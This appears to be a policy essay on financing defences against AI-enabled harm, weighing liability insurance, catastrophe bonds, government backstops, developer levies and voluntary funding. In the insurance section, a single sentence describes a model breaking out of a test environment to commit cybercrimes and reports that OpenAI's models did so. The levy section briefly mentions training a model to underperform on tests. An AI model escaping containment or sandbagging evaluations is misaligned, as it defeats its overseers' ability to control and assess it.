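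The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory insurance modeled on the nuclear industry's. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, objects that reactors are few and have known locations and a single regulator, while businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. This seriously complicates deciding which losses a fund should cover. It matters less for deciding who must buy insurance, since there are only a handful of frontier developers.

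### When insurers make companies more careful

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard, the carelessness that insurance itself encourages. Something must already be making companies careless, and the insurer must reduce that carelessness by more than insurance adds to it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though he says the company didn't fund the research.

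He had previously thought the main problem was that developers couldn't pay. He then looked at their finances and found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a sudden $20 billion liability, although many start-ups could not. He now gives more weight to other pressures. Developers are racing for a market they expect to be enormous. Each pays the full cost of its safety research, but competitors share the benefits. A disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all, so each is tempted to rely on the others' caution. Founders of young technology companies also tend to be optimists. The first row of the table is therefore too generous, because it assumes that a rich developer calculates its risks correctly and acts on the result.

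Evidence on how insurance affects companies' behavior is mixed, and the effect seems to depend on the size of the potential loss. Trout cites studies in which insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes led companies to pollute more. Insurance against large accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, appears to have made companies more careful. A big potential loss gives the insurer a reason to send inspectors. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million receive far more attention than smaller ones.

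American Nuclear Insurers, which covers power stations' liability to the public, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. It was already insuring operators when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. The industry afterward set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspections now influence the premiums of a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the federal regulator, and two of the company's top executives lost their jobs. But government inspectors could also close a plant, so it's hard to say how much of the later improvement in safety came from insurers.

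Trout concludes that a specialized mutual insurer covering the major AI developers would work best. It would keep the benefits of any safety research it paid for, because no competing insurer could copy the results and offer a lower price. He would also forbid developers from meeting the requirement through a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A pure captive moves money within a company and brings in no outside judgment of the risk.

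Trout's conclusions apply more to accidents than to misuse. One of his central cases is a model that breaks out of a test environment and commits cybercrimes, much as OpenAI's models did in July. Insurers have a harder time with deliberate attacks because attackers change their methods and may move to another target when one is protected. An insurer could still require a developer to vet its customers, but Trout's evidence gives less reason to expect this to prevent many attacks.

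### Charity hazard

A family that expects the government to rebuild its house after a flood may buy too little flood insurance, or none. Economists call this charity hazard. Trout also applies the term to companies that have less reason to take care because public help might limit their losses. The help might be a bailout or a favorable government contract. He also includes relief for victims and free emergency services, which he counts as costs the responsible company has passed on to others.

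Disease surveillance and cyber response only partly fit this description, because a liable developer can sensibly spend less on safeguards where public defenses limit the damage. The distortion in the example comes from the $5 billion that the state spends and doesn't recover. If compulsory insurance also covered response costs, the fair premium would rise by $50 million a year, which is the value of the subsidy the developer now receives.

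Companies may also repay public help later. Trout found little sign that the help given after the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill was a lasting subsidy, although the companies responsible relied on government crews and money during the emergency. Under Price-Anderson, insurers handle part of the response themselves, standing ready to send claims staff and pay immediate relief after a nuclear accident. An insurer could do the same for people who had to leave their homes during an outbreak, but it could hardly trace their contacts or order a quarantine.

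### Insurers in place of hired auditors

Several American proposals would have government-licensed private organizations check developers' safety. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such organizations. Connecticut has enacted a voluntary pilot. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) argues that a developer that chooses and pays its verifier will look for a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly shopped for agencies that would give their securities high ratings.

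Weil would give the verifier's job to an insurer, which loses money if it underestimates the danger. He points to Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers, who needed honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, and Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn. Customers put less pressure on AI developers, since many of the people an AI model could harm never chose to use it.

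The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay their claims, as insurance regulators already do. This would be easier than judging which models were safe. Insurers would do that themselves or hire specialists to do it. An insurer would cover the developer rather than each model and renew the policy every year. It would reassess the premium if the developer undertook a large new training run or decided to publish a model's weights.

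But developers could shop for a lenient insurer too. In the example, an insurer that charged $100 million a year instead of $250 million would win the business, and it would have about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a claim (0.99 to the tenth power). The manager who set the price might have left by the time anyone found out it was too low. Weil's argument is therefore strongest for harms so frequent that an insurer that charges too little soon loses money.

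Weil accepts that mandatory insurance fails for the most extreme catastrophes, because an insurer that would go bankrupt anyway has no more at stake than a hired auditor. For those risks, he would make insurers publish their assessments and bear liability for false ones, and he would keep public oversight. He also expects that the precautions insurers demand against ordinary losses, such as stronger containment during testing, would make the worst cases less likely. This seems right for cybersecurity, where an accident and a catastrophe can begin with the same failure, but it is less clear for biology, where there may be few small losses to learn from.

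### Setting a price without a history of losses

Nobody has records of AI-assisted attacks comparable to the millions of collisions a car insurer can look up. But insurers have covered new risks before, and Weil mentions satellite launches with no history of losses and nuclear reactors that had never melted down. Insurers charge more when they are unsure of a risk, and he thinks this extra charge would encourage AI developers to make their systems easier to evaluate.

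The nuclear insurers' record is encouraging. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that in the 1970s they estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the latest government report estimated one per 20,000. The insurers' estimate proved roughly right, but serious reactor accidents are so rare that very few events support it.

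Trout adds that testing an AI model is far cheaper than testing a reactor, because specialists can try to make the model misbehave. Such testing helps more with hacking than with biological attacks, which nobody can safely test from start to finish.

Even a crude premium could do some good. Suppose an insurer knows how widely people use a model but can't judge the developer's safeguards, so it charges a flat $250 million. The developer has no reason to buy the $110 million safeguard. But it also won't release the model if customers value it at only $230 million, which is the right decision because the model would do $250 million of expected harm.

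Cyber insurance is a less favorable precedent. CSIS summarizes research by the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while requiring little of their customers. Insurers also reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance more attacks. Trout describes cases in which lawyers supplied by insurers kept investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because the findings might have proved negligence. This reduced what the company owed but left it knowing less about the attack. He reports that insurers have since begun scanning customers' systems continuously and requiring basic protections such as multi-factor authentication.

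CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents, with voluntary, anonymous reports of routine failures and compulsory reports of severe ones. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers will regulate AI well, also want regulators to collect such data. The data would first help insurers price common failures more accurately. Insurers would learn little about the chance of an engineered pandemic from a database that doesn't contain one.

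### Why insurers are pulling back

Many insurers are trying to cover less AI risk. CSIS says that more than 60 American insurance providers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from business policies, and that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to refuse any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, this wording would let the insurer refuse a claim merely because someone alleged that AI was involved. The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, and CSIS's chief concern is that they will slow AI adoption.

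Developers have trouble buying insurance as well. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks in 2025, and specialist AI insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Coverage of $300 million is just over 1 percent of the $25 billion attack in the example. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

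One cause is that a single fault can produce many claims at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 million claim, so it expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than $200 million in one year, so it needs only modest reserves. If all 1,000 customers use the same AI model and one defect harms them all, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then owe $10 billion in one year. The average cost is the same, but the insurer must keep $10 billion available, and its investors will want a return on that money.

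The other limit is how much cover a developer can buy. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion from all its insurers together. In the example, the policy would pay $20 billion of the $25 billion cost, and the safeguard would cut the fair premium by $100 million, which is less than the safeguard's price. The safeguard would be worth buying only if the developer also had at least $2 billion of its own money at risk. Private insurance would cover a tiny fraction of the cost of a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19.

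A law that required more insurance than anyone would sell would effectively ban frontier AI. Weil says that when a developer can't afford the premium for a dangerous practice, the system is working. That's true if the premium is high because the practice is dangerous. But the premium may instead be high because insurers can't see how the company operates or don't have enough capital, and then a careful developer could be priced out along with a reckless one.

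CSIS reports that the insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a dedicated AI market to develop as the cyber market did, which would ease the shortage. It also reports that several insurers have begun, without government help, to sell policies that explicitly cover AI. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to become mainstream, and CSIS thinks AI businesses can't wait that long.

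### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already sell some of their hurricane and earthquake risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers do the same. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a high yearly return. If a defined AI disaster occurred, the entity would pay out some or all of the money and the investors would lose that amount. Because the money would already be set aside, the payout would not depend on an insurer staying solvent.

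The developer's payment would depend partly on an independent index of its safety practices, much as a borrower's interest rate depends on its credit rating. This would reward good safeguards only if the raters who compiled the index were honest, and raters paid by developers would have the conflict of interest that worries Weil.

Under the proposal's assumptions, investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money in an average year. They would charge enough to cover that loss, plus four to six times that amount for taking an uncertain risk, so the developer would pay 10 to 14 percent of the cover each year. If five developers each paid $10 million, their $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. By the proposal's estimate, the market might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which is at most a fifth of the cost of the attack in the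 example.

By the same formula, uncertainty can make insurance cost far more than the expected harm. Investors would want 5 to 7 percent a year to accept a 1 percent yearly chance of losing everything. Cover for the full $25 billion would then cost between $1.25 billion and $1.75 billion a year, although the expected harm is $250 million. The safeguard would save the developer at least $625 million, so the developer would certainly buy it. But the developer would also buy safeguards that cost several times the harm they prevented, or give up models that were worth releasing.

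Unlike a hurricane, a major AI incident would probably push down the share prices of AI companies, so investors would lose money on the bonds just as the rest of their portfolios fell. The proposal suggests that they could bet against technology shares to offset this. It also argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, regulators would learn that the risk might be higher than they had assumed. However, a lack of buyers might show only that investors didn't know how to judge the risk.

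The bonds could pay after a court awards damages, which is accurate but slow. They could pay after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, which is faster but may not match the real harm. They could also pay when AI-related losses across the industry pass a threshold. This avoids arguments over which company was responsible but weakens each company's reason to be careful.

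A measurable trigger could also release money to public agencies without a court finding the developer liable, an advantage the proposal doesn't mention. Legislators could require developers to issue such bonds and name state health departments among the recipients, which would avoid the free public services doctrine. The trigger would still need to connect an outbreak to a particular developer's model.

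### Who pays above the limit

A backstop is a promise, usually by the state, to cover losses above what firms and insurers can pay. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism, and construction projects stalled because banks wouldn't lend without that coverage. In response, Congress created a program in 2002 in which the federal government shares the cost of very large terrorism losses, up to $100 billion a year.

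CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop for AI, and cites an industry report co-written by researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Private insurance would pay about the first $500 million, an industry fund would pay the next tens of billions, and the government would pay only after that. CSIS says this follows the nuclear model, in which, by its account, the federal government backs both private layers. That account fits the original law on commercial reactors better than the current one.

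The thin first layer of insurance would give developers little incentive to improve safety. In the example, the fair premium for $500 million of cover is $5 million a year, and the safeguard would reduce it by $2.5 million. Most of the incentive would have to come from the industry fund, and payments into it would need to depend on how careful each developer was. Nuclear operators' shared payments don't vary with how careful each operator is, since every reactor owes the same maximum.

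Free government cover would also be a subsidy. Suppose that private insurance pays the first $10 billion of an attack and the government promises the remaining $15 billion. The developer's premium is $100 million, and the safeguard would cut it by only $50 million, so the developer doesn't buy the safeguard. The government's promise has an expected cost of 0.01 × $15 billion, or $150 million a year, which the safeguard would have halved. If the government charged the developer for that risk and charged less for safer models, the safeguard would save the developer another $75 million. The total saving would then be $125 million, enough for the developer to buy the safeguard.

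In the example, the public would be giving away $150 million of protection a year, whether or not an attack ever came. CSIS says the backstop would cost nothing if optimists about the insurance market are right, because it would never be used. But a promise to pay has value even in years when nobody claims on it, just as fire insurance is worth something to a homeowner whose house doesn't burn down.

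Governments have a poor record of charging properly for such promises. Trout notes that the federal flood insurance program has struggled to set accurate prices, and that the terrorism program collects roughly flat charges, only after a loss. The American terrorism program also appears to have encouraged insurers to take more risk than similar programs abroad have. But he credits the terrorism and nuclear programs with leading private companies to buy and sell more insurance, so a backstop can expand private cover even when the government misprices it.

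For disasters too large for any insurer, Trout suggests that the government sell the insurance and charge each developer according to its risk. He acknowledges that this premium would in effect be a Pigouvian tax, and that the government could spend the money on preventing disasters instead of saving it to pay for the damage.

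## Charging developers a levy to fund public defenses

A levy is a compulsory charge on a defined group of firms. A government could use one to collect money from developers before an attack and spend it on epidemiologists instead of saving it for victims. Unlike an insurance premium, a levy gives the developer no cover, so the developer would still have to pay any damages a court awarded. But the government can collect a levy without tracing an attack to a model. And because a legislature imposes the charge by statute, the free public services doctrine doesn't bar it.

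### Two ways to set the amount

Legislators can impose a corrective levy, which charges each developer for the extra harm that its release is expected to cause, or a funding levy, which divides the budget of a public service among developers.

In the earlier invented example, a $110 million safeguard halves a 1 percent yearly chance of an attack that costs victims $20 billion and the state $5 billion. If the developer already compensates victims in full, a corrective levy should cover only the state's costs, which come to 0.01 × $5 billion, or $50 million a year, without the safeguard and $25 million with it. The safeguard would then save the developer $100 million in damages and $25 million in levy, so the developer would buy it. To set this levy, the government must know the chance of an attack, the cost of the response and how well the safeguard works.

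A funding levy requires none of those figures. If B is the yearly budget of the service, each developer pays

B × (its own base ÷ the base of all developers together)

where the base is whatever the government measures, such as revenue. Suppose that a new monitoring program costs $300 million a year and the developer earns a third of the industry's revenue. It pays $100 million. The government has to know what the laboratories cost and what the companies earned, and it can find both in ordinary accounts.

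Faivre and Cen make the same point about paying for AI oversight. They argue that the rate of a levy meant to fund public capacity need not closely track the harm done by each additional unit of the activity, and they would keep it as low as the budget allows. They cite the fees that fund tobacco regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration. Congress fixed the total at $712 million a year, and the agency divides it among companies largely by market share, without having to work out how many deaths each brand causes.

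The drawback of this simplicity is that the developer in the example owes $100 million whether or not it buys the safeguard, so the levy gives it no incentive to buy. A corrective levy does provide that incentive, but if it works, the developer buys the safeguard and the revenue falls from $50 million to $25 million, while the laboratory costs as much to run as before.

Legislators could combine the two by giving developers with good safeguards a discount on a funding levy. In the example, the right discount is $25 million, the amount the safeguard saves the state. The discount need not be exact, because the developer would buy the safeguard with any discount above $10 million. But a $50 million discount would be too large, because the developer would then also buy a version that cost $140 million and prevented only $125 million of harm.

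Legislators would still need a reason to charge developers a levy instead of charging everyone. The budget for these defenses also pays for tracking influenza, so legislators would have to decide how much of it AI companies should cover. That is harder than dividing the share among the companies.

### What to charge for

Faivre and Cen suggest choosing a base close to the harmful activity if the levy is meant to correct behavior, and one close to revenue or profits if it is meant to raise money. A corrective levy also needs a base that the developer can still reduce.

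AI revenue is easy to measure for a company that sells little else. It is harder to measure for Google, which uses AI in products it sold long before chatbots existed and could relabel sales to keep them out of the levy. Faivre and Cen suggest holding companies to their own marketing, so that a product advertised as AI counts as AI. This would also discourage companies from exaggerating their use of AI. But a revenue levy charges a translation service the same rate as a tool for designing viruses, and it collects almost nothing from a company that gives its model's weights away, however dangerous the model is.

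A levy on profits would share these faults and raise money less reliably, since a developer still losing money would pay nothing. Faivre and Cen think that taxes on unusually high profits may be a suitable response to the dangers of large models, because these taxes fall on the companies that gain most. They accept that such taxes don't distinguish good uses from bad ones.

Computing power is a better sign of danger than revenue, because the most capable models generally take the most computing to train. A charge on computing would encourage developers to train more efficiently, which saves electricity but doesn't make the finished model safer. Large developers would have a reason to build their own data centers if the charge applied only to rented computing, and some would stop just below the threshold if it had one. A charge on all computing would also make safeguards more expensive, because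 OpenAI, for example, would pay it on the extra computing that its new monitoring uses.

Governments could instead charge for usage, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Although more use creates more opportunities for misuse, a token levy would charge a programmer checking his own code for flaws as much as an intruder searching someone else's. It would also encourage shorter answers, and it would miss the training of new models and any model people run on their own computers. Faivre and Cen think charges on use suit harms that grow with use, such as the strain on electricity supplies. Making a frontier model freely available without protections can do irreversible harm, so they would charge earlier, for the developer's own activity.

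Tested capability is the levy base that most closely tracks the danger. A government could charge only for models that give a novice real help with a weapon, and charge less when the safeguards withstand determined attempts to bypass them. Pan and Cheng's proposed global tax uses a base of this kind. But developers run many of the tests themselves, and if a high score cost $100 million, a developer would have a reason to test less thoroughly or to train the model to do badly on the test. Faivre and Cen consider lower taxes for systems that meet safety benchmarks, and warn that a company could pass the test without reducing the risk much. Independent testers would help, though they would have to keep revising the tests as models improved.

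The best compromise for funding public defenses seems to be a levy on developers' revenue, with a discount for safeguards that outsiders have tested. The levy would provide predictable funding, and a mistake in testing would affect one company's discount rather than the whole budget.

### Four existing levies

Governments already make some industries pay for public protection against the dangers connected with their business.

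| Charge | Who pays | Base and rate | What it funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Superfund excise taxes | Oil refiners and importers; makers and importers of chemicals | 16.4 cents a barrel of oil from 2023, rising with inflation; $0.44 to $9.74 a ton on 42 chemicals | Cleaning up polluted sites, especially where no polluter can pay |
| US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund | Oil refiners and importers | 9 cents a barrel, under a law that set the tax to expire at the end of 2025 | Federal spill response and damage claims that the spiller doesn't pay |
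| US nuclear emergency preparedness fees | Operators of nuclear power plants | A share of the program's budget, with a flat part for each site and a part based on its emergency exercises | Federal review and testing of emergency plans for the area around each plant |
| UK economic crime levy | Banks, law firms, casinos and other businesses under money-laundering rules, if their UK revenue exceeds £10.2 million | A fixed yearly fee of £10,000, £36,000 or £500,000, depending on revenue (2024–25 rates) | Government work against money laundering |

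The oil charge gives a refiner no reason to hire a safer tanker, because the refiner pays the same amount per barrel either way. The incentive to use safer tankers comes from liability under the Oil Pollution Act, and the levy covers costs that liability doesn't. After a spill, the Coast Guard can draw on the fund immediately, and the government then tries to recover the money from the company responsible. Up to $50 million a year is available for emergencies without a new vote in Congress. An AI fund could similarly pay a cyber-response team on the day of an attack, before any legal dispute over which model the attacker used is settled.

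Superfund also combines liability with a levy. Its taxes, which lapsed for more than 25 years, help pay to clean up sites whose polluters have disappeared or gone bankrupt.

The nuclear fees are the purest funding levy of the four. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) became responsible for checking whether state and local authorities could protect people living near a plant. The law requires FEMA to collect at least as much from operators as it expects to spend on the program. The agency bases the fees on the cost of its staff and exercises, so it doesn't need to estimate the chance of a meltdown.

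Only the British levy mainly addresses deliberate misuse by outsiders. A criminal launders money through a bank or casino whose business is otherwise lawful, much as an attacker might use a general-purpose AI model. Parliament introduced the levy in 2022 to raise about £100 million a year, without waiting for proof that a particular bank had handled a particular criminal's money. A bank with excellent checks pays the same as a careless one in the same revenue band, so the levy doesn't reward banks for being careful.

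This makes the economic crime levy the closest precedent, though an imperfect one. Money launderers usually need to use a regulated business at some point, whereas someone who attacks a hospital may not need a frontier model. The levy also pays for work almost entirely on financial crime, while a public health laboratory would spend most of its time on natural disease. British regulators already supervised the businesses that pay the levy, so they knew whom to bill. The rates are also far too low to copy. If OpenAI and Anthropic each paid the top fee of £500,000, the government would collect £1 million.

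FEMA's fees fit less well, because the emergency plans would be pointless without the nuclear plant. The plant's operator also benefits from what it pays for, since it can lose its license if the surrounding area isn't adequately prepared. But FEMA's way of setting the charge, which starts from the budget, is the better one to copy.

### Proposals for AI

In *Building an AI Superfund*, Frazier (2024) proposed billing developers after harm occurs. He modeled the proposal on Vermont's Climate Superfund Act rather than the federal Superfund taxes on oil and chemicals. Under Vermont's act, companies responsible for more than a billion metric tons of greenhouse gas emissions would pay a proportional share of what climate change has cost the state, including damage from the July 2023 floods. The money would fund repairs and preparations for future disasters.

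Frazier imagines that cyberattacks rise over five years and that investigators can trace a meaningful fraction of them to advances in AI. AI developers would then pay part of the public cost of recovery. The state would not have to prove that a particular model had caused a particular attack, but it would still have to know how many of the attacks AI had caused.

Frazier thought dividing the bill might be easier than people expect, because a handful of companies made the leading models. In October 2024, he counted 45 foundation models (models built for many different purposes) from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But counting models or users measures a company's size, not how much it contributes to hacking. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but nobody has found a comparable unit for help given to criminals. Frazier acknowledged that a fair division was "a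 big if" and expected lengthy litigation over Vermont's law, over which the federal government sued the state in 2025. Under his plan, as with liability, the first payment would arrive only after the attacks, too late to help prevent them.

Harvard's biosecurity report addresses funding that is needed before a crisis, but under its plan taxpayers would still pay. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe a cycle in which Congress spends heavily on disease monitoring during a crisis and cuts back afterward. The federal government put about $500 million into a national wastewater monitoring system between 2021 and 2024, all of it emergency money. The system reached less than half of the population and has never had a permanent budget. Private companies won't build laboratories or hire staff for a program that may lose its funding the following year.

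Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund that would allow contracts of five to ten years, paid for by mandatory appropriations that don't have to compete for money in each year's budget. They cite the highway and airport trust funds as examples of stable financing. Taxes on fuel and air travel supply much of the money for those funds, so drivers and passengers help pay for what they use. But Sherwood-Randall and colleagues model their own fund on one of Medicare's, which relies heavily on general tax revenue. Elsewhere, they suggest tax credits for organizations that adopt independent audits and other safeguards, which would move public money toward developers. Congress could put the proceeds of a levy on developers into the proposed trust fund without changing how the fund spent its money.

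*Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) also calls for long-term federal funding, on the grounds that private companies are unlikely to maintain facilities that may seldom be used. That is a good reason for the government to organize the work, but it leaves open whether the money should come from taxpayers or AI developers.

No bill introduced in Congress in 2026 appears to charge frontier developers and reserve the revenue by law for biosecurity or cyber defense. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes bills that would require audits, a way to shut systems down, and federal methods for finding and controlling AI agents. The draft Great American AI Act comes closer because it would spend public money on safety. It would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal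 body that tests AI models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also fund grants to make open-source software more secure, which would help the volunteers who now fix flaws without pay. Congress would still have to appropriate the money for this spending, which would ordinarily come from general taxation.

Judging by the center's current budget, a levy for testing alone would not need to raise much. Faivre and Cen report that the center could receive up to $10 million in fiscal 2026. They argue that a charge on the AI industry would be steadier than yearly appropriations, which change with political priorities.

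An opinion article published by Common Dreams in the autumn of 2026 proposed requiring frontier developers to get a federal license before selling shares to the public. To get one, a developer would need insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms." These funds would compensate victims, as liability insurance does, so they wouldn't necessarily pay for disease monitoring.

A levy would have one procedural advantage over most AI regulation. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax bills through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Other bills usually need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so they could pass a levy without Republican votes, but not most regulation. President Trump could still veto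 either, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

### Taxes meant to share AI wealth

The best-known plans to tax AI in 2026 have purposes other than funding public defenses. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would make AI companies with annual receipts of at least $200 million give the government half their stock. The government would pay out 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, which Sanders says could give everyone in the country as much as $1,000. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, notes that a threshold based on receipts includes companies that don't yet make a profit. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) lists housing and other public needs among the uses of the money.

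Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would use taxes on technology companies to help people who lose their jobs (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and other progressives have suggested taxing tokens and the energy that data centers use to spread the wealth of the AI boom (Bramwell, *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*, 2026).

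If AI were perfectly safe but put millions of people out of work, the case for Kelly's fund would be just as strong, but there would be no case for charging developers for biodefense. A tax meant to share wealth should also grow with the industry's profits, while a levy meant to fund a service should raise only what the service costs.

The two kinds of tax can still use the same base. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many options, including taxes on AI revenue, tokens, chips and windfall profits, and any of these could pay for either purpose. In arguing for such taxes, Ramzanali emphasizes fairness, the burden of data centers on nearby communities, layoffs, speculative investment and corporate power. Legislators who wanted a token tax to pay for epidemiologists would have to write that into the law.

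### What $1 billion a year would cost developers

OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion by the end of July. The two figures total about $105 billion. Both are unaudited run rates, which project recent revenue over a full year.

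A levy that raised $1 billion a year from these two companies alone would therefore take about 0.95 percent of their combined $105 billion in revenue. OpenAI would pay about $381 million and Anthropic about $619 million. The revenue figures change quickly. In late September, Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* cited unnamed sources for a much higher estimate of OpenAI's revenue, which would raise the combined total to about $135 billion and lower the rate to 0.74 percent. Including Google, Meta and other developers would lower the rate further.

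One billion dollars a year would be a large sum for the public services. It is about a third of CISA's 2024 budget and twice what the federal government spent on wastewater monitoring over several years. Paying the entire 2024 budgets of the CDC and CISA, about $12.1 billion, would take 11.5 percent of the two companies' revenue, but much of that money funds work unrelated to AI.

A levy of 1 percent of revenue can be a much larger share of profit. If companies couldn't raise their prices to cover it, one with a 10 percent profit margin would lose a tenth of its profit, and one already losing money would have larger losses.

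### New competitors

A levy could make it harder for new companies to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. A fixed fee would hurt them most, because $100 million is a minor expense for a company with $65 billion in revenue but more than a start-up could pay. A percentage of revenue would burden start-ups less, though they would still have to pay it before they made a profit.

Legislators can exempt small developers. The draft Great American AI Act would apply its reporting duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to National Law Review's *Tug of War* (2026). A levy with the same threshold would need careful drafting. If a company owed 1 percent of all its revenue once it reached $500 million, one more sale could cost it $5 million, and it might split in two to avoid the charge. Charging 1 percent only on revenue above $500 million would give companies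 little reason to stay small, since a company with $600 million would pay $1 million.

Exempting small companies would barely reduce what a funding levy raises, since the largest companies would supply nearly all the money anyway. The exemption would be a serious flaw in a corrective levy, which is meant to discourage harm, because a small company can also release a dangerous model.

Faivre and Cen think a tax may be easier on small companies than other regulation, because small companies already keep accounts and file returns. Faivre and Cen are more worried about political influence. Large developers can afford lobbyists and might win exemptions that leave smaller companies paying more.

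### Who finally pays

Developers would pay the levy to the government, but they might recover the money by raising prices. A 1 percent increase would raise a $20 subscription to $20.20. Hospitals, universities and government agencies buy AI services too, so higher prices would pass part of the levy on to taxpayers, whose costs it was meant to reduce.

How much of the levy customers pay depends on their alternatives. If a business can easily switch to a free model, the developer can't raise its price much, and the developer's investors pay more of the levy. The developer can pass more of it on to a business that has built its products around the developer's model. Faivre and Cen warn that the cost could fall on poorer users and on small companies that depend on the developers' services.

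They also argue that higher prices can help a corrective tax work, because people buy less of something harmful when it costs more. This is a weaker defense of a funding levy, since discouraging a teacher from using a chatbot makes nobody safer. The better defense is that somebody has to pay for the laboratory anyway, and general taxation would also charge people who never use AI.

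## Relying on developers' voluntary funding

A developer can give money without waiting for Congress to enact a levy or for someone to trace an attack to a model. In the summer of 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, gave $17.2 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit that looks for new pathogens in sewage and nasal swabs. If such gifts were large and dependable enough, governments might not need to bill developers.

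### What donors can do that governments find hard

SecureBio's *building a three day early warning* explains what the money will buy. Most disease monitoring looks for known pathogens, so it could miss an engineered virus that matches none of them. SecureBio instead reads all kinds of genetic material in a sample. SecureBio takes about 14 days to turn a sample into a usable result and aims to cut that to three within a year. Its laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week but has run well below that because supplies are expensive. A donor can fix that kind of shortage quickly, while the trust fund that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose for similar work would need Congress to act first.

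Donors can also pay for a method before anyone knows whether it works at scale. SecureBio hopes its results will show governments what a larger system would cost and deliver.

Developers have tools and expertise that agencies lack. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had decided not to release the model generally because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. A hospital or small agency couldn't have used the model to find those flaws just by spending more, because Anthropic wasn't selling it to the public.

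Gifts can also cross borders more easily than tax revenue. OpenAI is funding a project at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, to help researchers in different countries warn one another about biological risks from AI. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to* quotes the nonprofit's Hayley Severance, who says that differing national rules leave laboratories unsure what they may share.

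Supporters of voluntary funding needn't claim that it is enough. When Sam Altman announced the Foundation's plans for 2026, he warned of new threats from AI and said that "no company can sufficiently mitigate these on its own" (Business Today, *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm, pledges $1 billion*).

### Cash

The OpenAI Foundation has made by far the largest pledge. In October 2025, it promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its term for society's ability to cope with the risks of AI. Its chair wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programs.

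Biosecurity is only part of the resilience program, which also covers the safety of AI models and their effects on young people. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the program, added cybersecurity to the list in *Resilience in the age of AI*. He said the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants. In biology, he wants to fund earlier detection of outbreaks, protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and medical treatments. Neither he nor Taylor gave biosecurity a budget of its own.

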